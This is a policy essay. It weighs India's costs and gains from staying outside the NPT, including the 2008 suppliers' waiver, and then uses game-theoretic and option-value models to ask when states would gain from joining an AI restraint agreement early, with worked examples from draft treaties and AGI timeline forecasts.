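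In May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests, citing the threat from a nuclear-armed neighbour, and Pakistan tested within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions on India but soon lifted them. Langlois, in *Knocking the NPT*, attributes this to the harm the sanctions did to American companies, though the United States also had wider reasons to want better relations with India.

### What the suppliers waived in 2008

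On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would try to change American law and international rules so that India could take part fully in civil nuclear trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes the offer as part of a broader partnership. Congress passed an enabling law in December 2006, and in August 2008 the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement for India's civil plants. Bush then needed the consent of all 45 members of the suppliers' group.

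When the group met in Vienna that September, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted to stop trade if India tested again and to ban selling India technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since either can produce material for bombs. India insisted on a "clean" exemption. Its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated an existing promise not to test, and on 6 September the last objectors gave way after three days of talks. One diplomat told Reuters that many members felt the Americans had pressured them and that the decision met with "complete silence".

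The waiver lifted the full-scope rule for India alone. The table compares India's position with that of an ordinary member of the treaty.

| | Non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT | India, 1992–2008 | India after the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | No treaty ban | No treaty ban |
| International inspection | All nuclear material | Some facilities | Facilities India declares civil |
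| Imported reactors and fuel | Available | Mostly unavailable | Available for inspected facilities |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Suppliers exercise restraint | Mostly unavailable | Suppliers exercise restraint |

*India NSG Exemption* (2008) records that, in return, India promised to separate its civil facilities from its military ones, sign a stronger inspection agreement, tighten its export controls and not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology. Parekh adds that India placed fourteen power reactors under inspection and closed the Canadian-supplied research reactor that had produced the plutonium for the 1974 test. These were real concessions, but India could keep making weapons in its uninspected plants, so the Arms Control Association considered the stronger inspection agreement largely symbolic.

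The waiver doesn't end trade automatically if India tests. Any supplier can call a meeting, but because the group works by consensus, a single friendly government could prevent a collective cut-off. New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become void after a test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. American law is stricter and requires US nuclear trade with India to stop after a test unless the president intervenes. India kept the right to test, but it would probably lose nuclear trade if it did.

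The peace group WILPF claimed that the waiver broke the NPT's rules. Whether it did depends on how Article III is read, which is disputed. On the stricter reading, the suppliers had no right to make an exception, while on the looser one, the 1992 rule was their own policy and they could waive it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) begins by stating a wish for "the widest possible implementation" of the treaty, even though the waiver made joining it less useful to India.

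### Trade since the waiver

Fuel arrived fairly quickly. India's inspection agreement came into force in May 2009, and by March 2012 the French company AREVA had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Reactor deals progressed much more slowly. In 2008 India said it intended to buy American power stations with at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity, and in 2009 AREVA signed a memorandum on building up to six reactors. But in August 2010 India's parliament passed a law that made both suppliers and operators liable for damage from an accident. By June 2012 American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, and French and Russian companies had similar worries about the law. In August 2026 India was still trying to attract suppliers and planned to open the sector to private and foreign investors and to proven foreign technology, according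 to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

This sequence helps show what India lost by staying out of the treaty. If the suppliers' rule had been the only thing limiting Indian nuclear power, reactor construction should have surged once the rule ended. Fuel sales did rise, so the rule probably had restricted India's fuel supply. But progress on reactors was slow, which suggests that India's own laws and finances would have limited its nuclear industry even if it had been a member.

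Some sellers remained cautious because India was outside the treaty. Australia, which has about 28% of the world's uranium resources, signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014 but didn't complete the arrangements for exports until 9 July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). Namibia agreed to sell uranium in 2009 but hasn't delivered any. Parekh blames Namibia's obligations under Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty.

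### The bid to join the suppliers' group

The waiver let India buy from the group's members but gave it no say in the group's rules. When suppliers moved in 2011 to deny it enrichment and reprocessing technology, India could not vote against the change. Its foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament that India expected the suppliers to honour the 2008 exemption, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011).

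India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. That June, members meeting in Seoul took no decision and agreed to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The group considers NPT membership among other factors but does not strictly require it. India's supporters point out that France belonged to the group long before it joined the treaty, but France could join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state whenever it liked, which weakens the comparison.

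China leads the opposition, arguing that the group can't consider India without also considering other states outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, which applied in the same year. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland have also objected to admitting a state outside the treaty. India is still not among the group's 48 members. Slovakia repeated its support for India's bid in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, but the group decides by consensus, so such support achieves little while China refuses.

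### Adding up the gains and losses

India's main gain is its nuclear arsenal. It had a hostile nuclear neighbour and no ally that would promise to defend it, so it had a better reason to want a bomb than Italy or Japan did. It is hard to judge how much the bomb has protected India, because nobody knows what China would have done if India had stayed unarmed. India also kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors and remained free to test weapons.

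Nuclear trade was both a gain and a loss for India. A waiver in 2008 let India buy fuel and reactors without joining the treaty, but an ordinary member could have bought them all along. The waiver ended a penalty that had lasted 34 years, counting from India's first nuclear test, and 16 years in its strictest form. The loss of imported fuel was a serious problem because India has little uranium of its own.

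Isolation may also have encouraged Indian engineers to develop technology at home. In October 2026 India told the UN General Assembly that its fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026). A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The design suits India, which plans eventually to run reactors on fuel made from its plentiful thorium. But India might well have pursued breeders anyway, so this is at most a small benefit of staying out.

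Pakistan's bomb is probably the largest loss, because India's stronger conventional forces became harder to use once both countries had nuclear weapons. India's refusal to join was only partly responsible, since Pakistan's leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India. But India's 1974 nuclear test made it much harder for any Pakistani government to abandon the effort. Membership would have let inspectors show Pakistan that India was not building weapons, much as Argentina and Brazil later reassured each other, though it is doubtful that Pakistan would have trusted the result.

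By postponing its decision about whether to build a bomb, India also lost the chance to join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. It could hardly have known about the cut-off date in time, because the date had already passed when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties in August 1967. It also may not have been able to build a device by then. The example suggests a risk that the simple option model leaves out. A government that waits in order to keep one option open can lose a more valuable one if others set a deadline in the past.

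Whether India came out ahead depends almost entirely on how much the bomb improved its security against China. If it helped a great deal, refusing to join made sense despite the lost trade. If it helped only a little, India gave up decades of easier imports and ended up with a second nuclear-armed neighbour. Either way, India did not benefit from learning anything while it waited, because it never identified anything that would have led it to join.

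### Does holding out pay?

Critics of the waiver thought it showed states that they could build a bomb, wait and still get nuclear trade. One diplomat at the Vienna meeting asked, "NPT RIP?" The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* notes that several suppliers feared the exemption would weaken the distinction between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. South Korea and Italy had ratified the treaty largely to secure reactors and fuel, and India now had access to the same goods without giving up its arsenal.

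Defenders reply that India earned an exception by not helping other countries to get the bomb, whereas the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Parekh, who favours Indian membership of the suppliers' group, thinks a country's record should count for more than its treaty status. But India had a good record in 1992 too, when the suppliers shut it out. The main change by 2005 was that the United States wanted a closer partnership with India, and it spent three years persuading others to accept the exception. France and Russia also had a commercial reason to agree, because they had preliminary nuclear agreements with India ready to sign.

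Pakistan and Israel are the best test of whether holding out was enough to win a waiver. Squassoni (2008) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that the 1992 rule shut out both countries along with India. The Arms Control Association dates Israel's ability to build a device to about 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and still has American support, so it has stayed outside the treaty without asking for the kind of recognition India received. In the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. That tolerance did not last, and Pakistan came to depend on China. Both countries have held out as long as India, but the suppliers have given neither a similar waiver.

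The comparison supports the view that India received a favour because of its importance. Ten years after the deal, people were still arguing about whether India "had it easy" (Stimson Center, 2018). Compared with Pakistan it plainly did, though it had to wait a long time. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a benefit arriving in 2008 was worth in 1968 only about 1.5% of its face value. Even if India's leaders had foreseen the waiver, it would have been a poor reason to refuse the treaty.

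The precedent could still encourage a future holdout, but perhaps less than critics fear. Suppose exclusion from trade costs a state 10 a year forever, a total loss of 100 in present value. If the state is certain to get a waiver after 16 years, the loss falls only to about 81. If it expects a one-in-three chance of that waiver, the loss is about 94. Most of the penalty disappears only if suppliers give in quickly. A waiver after three years, for example, would cut the loss to about 27.

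## Which states would gain from joining an AI agreement early

An AI restraint agreement would divide states by how close they are to building the most capable systems, much as the NPT divided them by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. The United States leads, China follows closely, and most other states have no frontier AI programme and depend on imported chips.

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two countries' best models differ by only 2.7% according to Stanford University's AI Index (Caixin Global, 2026). Both figures could be right, since a few months of progress may add only a few points to a test score. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a seven-month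 lead and notes that states' incentives to join may depend sensitively on this gap.

### An agreement or a race

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that governments would check or enforce through tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. They model two rival powers that can cooperate or race. They built the model to find out when a member would cheat, but they also apply it to the decision to join. It has four quantities:

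- U(C) is the worth of cooperating under the agreement, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the worth of winning an unrestricted race.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it defects or, at the point of entry, if it stays out.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state does better to cooperate if

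U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie, for example, set the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first figure is a compromise between a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, which might put winning at 2 to 10, and one that only wants to keep its present position, which would put it near 1. The second figure draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher without coordination. With these values, a state should cooperate if its chance of winning is below 74%.

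A leader with an 80% chance of winning would therefore stay out, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. The leader would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%. At 20%, for example, racing would be worth only 0.96. Above 33%, even a state that was certain to win should join. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which would be 67%, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W).) Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance might still find it worthwhile to join, but this is true only if the risk is higher than in their example.

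The follower has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth only 0.27 to it and the agreement makes it 0.73 better off. It could therefore offer the leader concessions, such as better trade terms or more say over the rules. If the follower loses as much from each concession as the leader gains, concessions worth between 0.08 and 0.73 in total leave both better off than a race. But they might keep racing while they bargain over the 0.65 between those limits, as in Fearon's war-of-attrition model.

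Assuming that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe makes the agreement look too attractive. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0.3, racing is worth about 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the follower. The leader then needs a larger concession, and the follower will offer less.

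### What a later chance to join would change

The model compares joining with never joining, so it omits the option of joining later. In practice, a state that leads in AI could race for another year and then join.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 0 or 40%, with even odds, and the leader will learn which within a year. If it had to make a permanent choice now, it would join, because joining is worth 1 and racing, at an average risk of 20%, is worth 0.96. If it can wait, it will race if there is no danger, which is worth 1.2, and join if the risk is 40%, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth 1.1, ignoring any discount for time. So the leader would accept a now-or-never offer but turn down one that stays open. To get it to join immediately when it could wait, the follower would have to offer a concession worth at least 0.1.

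Waiting also carries the risk that the race will end before the leader can join, but in this example the leader should still wait unless the chance of that is above 71%. The follower's progress matters more. If the follower catches up enough during the year to cut the leader's chance of winning to 60%, even a race with no danger is worth only 0.9. The leader would then join no matter what it learned, so it would gain nothing by waiting. It would also have less bargaining power when it joined.

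Racing is worth at most 0.3 to the follower, even if there is no danger. No news about the danger could make it regret joining, so by Bernanke's principle it has no reason to wait for such news. It would regret joining only if it learned that it had more than a two-thirds chance of overtaking the leader and winning. A follower that expects such a breakthrough may have a reason to delay joining.

The follower also can't rely on a later offer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise in advance to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Both might agree, because a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. The earlier argument for agreeing before states know who will gain is stronger here, because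 the winner might never need the loser's cooperation again.

### Whether the agreement preserves the lead

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader is harder to persuade than the follower. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a leader and a follower each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, or to pause for safety. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. Losing control harms both states by an amount C, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1.

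If both pause, the leader stays ahead and is as likely to win eventually as if both had raced, so it gives up very little. The follower, however, sees a paused leader as a chance to overtake. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation).

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
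|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | C below 1.6 | Never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 80% | C below 2.9 | C from 2.9 to 3.1 | Never | C above 3.1 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | C from 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | C above 3.7 |

In the second row, a follower that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 20% to 53%. It will pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least about three times as bad as a safe win would be good. When the two states are level, they may still race until losing control would be almost nine times as bad, because each fears that the other will race if it pauses.

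The two models give different results mainly because Aarne and Petrie assume that members of an agreement share power roughly equally, so the leader gives up its advantage, while Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader keeps it. A leader therefore has more reason to join early if the terms protect its position, and a follower has more reason if they narrow the gap. It may be hard to write terms that attract both.

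Roussel and colleagues' model also leaves out waiting, because each state chooses only once. They suggest that in a longer game a state might pause until it had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival.

### What draft agreements offer latecomers

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

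Members could keep models of any size that they had trained before the agreement took effect, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a deadline for accession or explains how a state accedes. The draft's incentives to join are in its rules on chips and enforcement.

| | Member | State outside |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
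| Buying chipmaking equipment | Needs American and Chinese consent | Presumption of denial |
| Renting members' chips remotely | Possible, with monitoring | Possible, with monitoring, but members could ban it |
| Working towards superintelligence | Risks sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack | Same |
| Changing the rules | Can recommend changes | No formal role |

The NPT doesn't authorise attacks on states outside it. Under this draft, members would agree in advance that force might be justified against outsiders.

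The United States and China would form the first executive council, which could amend the agreement without the consent of other members. A latecomer therefore couldn't be sure what text it would eventually join, unlike a latecomer to the NPT. But an ordinary early member would have no vote on amendments, so joining early would give it access to chips but little influence. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might give seats to states with special leverage over AI development. Such a state may do better to ask for a seat before it joins the agreement.

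Leaving would be difficult because a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The NPT has no such rule. In the earlier example, the right to leave easily removed most of the advantage of waiting, so these exit conditions give a cautious state more reason to delay. They also give it a reason to join, because they make other members' promises more believable.

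Finke proposes a shorter commitment of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit on training. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

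A renewable five-year term makes early membership safer for a state that leads in AI, because the state is not committing itself indefinitely. It may also benefit latecomers. A state that joined after four years would accept only one year of limits before the agreement came up for renewal, and would presumably have a say in what followed. Early members could discourage late joining by setting a date after which new members must accept a longer term.

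*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", probably among American allies and without China at first. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that followed international safety rules. A state that refused could comply later and regain access, but it would still lose by waiting because chips go out of date quickly. Suppose up-to-date chips are worth 10 units a year to a state, and an ageing stock loses 40% of its remaining value each year. Without new supplies, the state would lose 4 units in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 7.8 in the third. Joining would prevent further losses but wouldn't recover earlier ones.

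Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to their agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems each year and give notice of large training runs. Other countries could make similar disclosures voluntarily. Later they would negotiate the limits on training and test ways to verify them, before bringing the full agreement into force.

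Two rival countries could join an AI agreement in stages, much as Argentina and Brazil exchanged visits to each other's nuclear sites before they accepted inspectors. The early stages would let the country ahead in AI learn about its rival while giving up very little. But neither country would have to limit its AI training until the last stage, so developers would have plenty of warning that a ban was coming.

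### How far the nuclear cases apply

A state that leads in AI and could keep its existing models under an agreement would be in a similar position to France or China under the NPT, but it would have more to give up. The NPT let France and China keep building warheads, while the AI leader would have to stop training stronger models. Warheads also stay useful for decades, whereas the leader's existing models would soon be much weaker than those trained by states outside the agreement.

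Other states would need the leader in AI much more than they needed France or China in 1970. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. An AI agreement could hardly begin without the leader, so the leader has a strong bargaining position, but its delay also prolongs the race.

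A follower that had trained no model above the limit by the cut-off date would resemble India. It would have to accept a lower status for as long as the limit lasted, and the closer it was to exceeding the limit, the less willing it would be to stop. A state with capable developers but no large model of its own and no seat on the council would fit this case better than China. Although China is the closest follower, its developers have already trained models above the proposed limit, and it would have a veto on the council.

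Such a state would still be better off than India in one respect, because it could copy what others had built. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement couldn't stop people from using models that developers had already released. The cut-off would therefore limit who could train new models much more than who could use powerful ones. The council could also raise the limit later.

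States that depend on imported chips resemble Italy and Japan, which ratified the NPT under pressure from nuclear suppliers. Chip suppliers could probably apply even more pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many of the steps in making advanced chips are each performed by a single company. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the restrictions, much as many states resented the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear members.

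But a state that couldn't buy chips would have alternatives that Italy and Japan lacked. It could download models, rent computing power abroad unless members banned it, or smuggle chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into China. Some of these alternatives might be enough for a state that only wanted to use AI, but they would be less useful to one that wanted to train its own frontier models.

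For most dependent states, the best time to join is probably when suppliers start to enforce the rule. Until then, they would benefit from other countries' restraint without accepting inspections. After that, their chips would become more outdated each year they stayed out. The main exceptions are states that produce something the agreement depends on. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for concessions before they cooperated, as China and India did in negotiations over the ozone layer.

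### Why an announced cut-off could speed up development

The cut-off date in Scher and colleagues' draft, unlike the NPT's, would still be in the future when states agreed to the text. Since members could keep any model they had trained by that date, announcing it would give developers a reason to hurry.

Suppose a developer plans to finish a model worth 100 six months after the proposed cut-off. It could finish before the cut-off by spending an extra 30, and having the model sooner would be worth an extra 5. Without an agreement, hurrying would reduce the developer's net gain from 100 to 75. But if the agreement takes effect on time, a developer that keeps to its schedule loses the whole 100. It should therefore hurry if it thinks the agreement has more than a 25% chance of taking effect on time, so even a proposal that will probably fail could speed up development.

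A short notice period wouldn't solve the problem. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours, and one equivalent to 1,000 could do so in 12 days. Developers would have little reason to stop at that level, since they could keep a model of any size. Leaders would try to train the strongest models they could, and states below the line would try to cross it before the period ended. If they cut back on safety testing to save time, the agreement would increase the danger for months before reducing it.

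Importers might also buy extra chips before an export rule took effect, though chips lose their value too quickly for this to help for long. Finke describes a similar problem when an agreement ends. Developers who were confident that a limit would expire on a known date could spend the preceding years preparing to expand as soon as it did.

Negotiators could copy the NPT and choose a cutoff date that had already passed. Members would have to stop using any model they had trained since that date. Inspectors would need to establish when developers trained each model, and nobody could recall a model that people had already downloaded. A state that had trained its models only after the cutoff would also have a grievance like India's.

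Alternatively, the leading states could freeze large training runs on the day they announced negotiations. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, once the agreement is in force, the head of its technical body could similarly tighten the limits immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. A freeze at the start would remove most of the incentive to hurry. But the leader would have to stop before it knew the terms, and a leader with an 80% chance of winning might demand a concession just for agreeing to the freeze.

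## What governments would learn by waiting on AI, and what waiting would cost

Governments may respond to proposals to limit AI by saying they don't yet know enough. They do face great uncertainty, and joining would be hard to undo, so an AI agreement meets two of the four conditions that make the option to wait valuable. It is less clear whether waiting would bring useful information in time, or whether a government could still join a worthwhile agreement afterward.

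### What a government could lose by joining too soon

Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 4%, a five-year limit that prevented the entire increase would leave an economy about 9% smaller than it would otherwise be. Scher and colleagues, who want a limit, accept that it would also end the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

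Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. According to Scher and colleagues, many put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, but estimates vary, partly because nobody knows how hard it will be to make very capable systems pursue the goals people intend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an April and May survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. These findings are compatible, since someone can expect a good outcome and still see a 10% chance of a terrible one, but they help explain why a government might hesitate to give up so much.

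Engineers are still developing ways to check remotely what a chip is doing, and owners could probably evade these checks if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would therefore need continuous physical access to data centres at first. A government with secrets in those buildings has a good reason to wait for less intrusive tools. Uncertainty about whether such tools will work can justify a delay, because governments can fund trials to find out.

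### Forecasts that differ by decades

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. If it comes this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

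The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

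The 2027 and 2050 dates could both be right because they refer to different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it matched professionals in every other office job. The group's second milestone is harder to reconcile with the survey. It requires more skill than the institute's definition, though not a commercial product or agreement among a panel. The group still thinks it may arrive more than twenty years sooner, so the two forecasts disagree, even allowing for the six months of evidence that emerged between them.

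This disagreement can reverse the advice to a government. Suppose the leading states together gain 5 from each year of unrestricted development and would lose 500 in a catastrophe that a limit would prevent. A year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 percentage point. Assume also that AI at this level has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The survey implies roughly a 20% chance that such AI exists by 2039, or about 1.5% a year. At that rate, a year's delay adds only 0.15 percentage points to the risk, so the states should wait. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, the delay adds about 5 points, and they should not wait. States that think each forecast is equally likely to be right should not wait either, since delay adds about 2.6 points. However, the figures for gains and losses are invented, and with a loss of only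 100 the threshold would rise to 5%.

### Evidence that changes within months

A government could wait for forecasters to agree, but their forecasts have changed quickly and not always in the same direction. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that change, and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

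| Published | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About 3–5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Several milestones | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027; Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given even odds of it before 2029 |

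The November change came mainly from one source. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though its range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

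Other forecasters have also revised their views. A Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The post called these guesses unstable.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. The panel since seems to have underestimated progress on at least one measure, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, counted in the hours an expert would need. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours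 before the survey closed.

Such surprises are a reason to give less weight to the latest dates, but they don't prove that the earliest ones are right. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In December 2025, a government relying on those dates would have felt safer about waiting. Eleven months later, it would have felt that it had almost no time left.

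A government that waits will therefore get plenty of new information, but it may lose the chance to join. In the earlier model of drifting values, a state facing 40% volatility waited until membership was worth about 3.7 times what it gave up by joining. If the offer also had a 10% chance of lapsing each month, the state would join once membership was worth about 1.3 times what it gave up.

### Why the answer may come too late

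Scher and colleagues object to the suggestion that governments should wait and pause later if necessary, because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. A government that waits for a clear sign of danger may therefore see it only after developers have built the dangerous system.

The same ignorance makes it hard to choose a limit. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling, which might prohibit many harmless training runs. Their argument is strong only if stopping too late is much worse than stopping too soon. They think it is, because members could lift a pause early if it proved unnecessary, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

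Damage short of extinction could also be hard to undo. If running an already trained model can cause a catastrophe, limits on training come too late. Governments then have to control how people use the model, which requires more invasive inspection. A model that can do AI research may find more efficient training methods that offset restrictions on chips, and rivals may copy it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

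Delay also makes inspection harder. Chips keep spreading, and states that come to see AI as vital to their security may build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist on a large scale yet. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has also fallen by about two-thirds each year. At the speeds given earlier, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete the largest training run allowed under the draft in 12 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, would need about two years. After three more years of progress at that rate, those 16 chips could in principle train an equally capable model in four weeks.

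Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. A government watching a steady trend could have little warning of the next jump.

The computing power needed to train AI would keep falling under an agreement that capped only computing power, which weakens the case for joining early because of that decline. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. If governments rejected those restrictions, joining early would slow the problem but not stop it.

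Unsure governments could also join with a right to leave. Finke expects their assessments of AI to change faster than in most areas of policy, so they will want a plausible way out. The four months' notice in Finke's proposal is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. Such a clause lets a government accept restrictions on AI development while it learns how serious the danger is, then leave if the danger proves small. But a rival would have the same right, and four months' notice of its return to the race might not be very reassuring to a country only seven months ahead.

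### Counting the delay in months

In the earlier worked example, joining immediately was worth 20, and a state could wait about ten years for an answer. Suppose instead that the offer has a 10% chance of lapsing each month, perhaps because a state has built a system that makes the limit pointless or has gained a lead it won't give up. Waiting three months for the answer is then worth about 43, so the state should still do it, but waiting a year is worth only 15, less than joining immediately. The longest worthwhile wait is between nine and ten months, or about 18 months if the monthly chance of lapsing is 5%. The example counts a lapsed offer as zero, so these limits would be shorter if a lapse meant an unrestricted race.

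Governments also need time to negotiate after they get their answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about two and a half years after the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, which had taken them years to reach. If an AI agreement took as long, governments that began with a finished draft at the end of 2027 would have a treaty in force in mid-2030. They can avoid some of this delay by negotiating and testing inspection methods while they wait, since neither step commits them to join.

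### The break-in at Hugging Face

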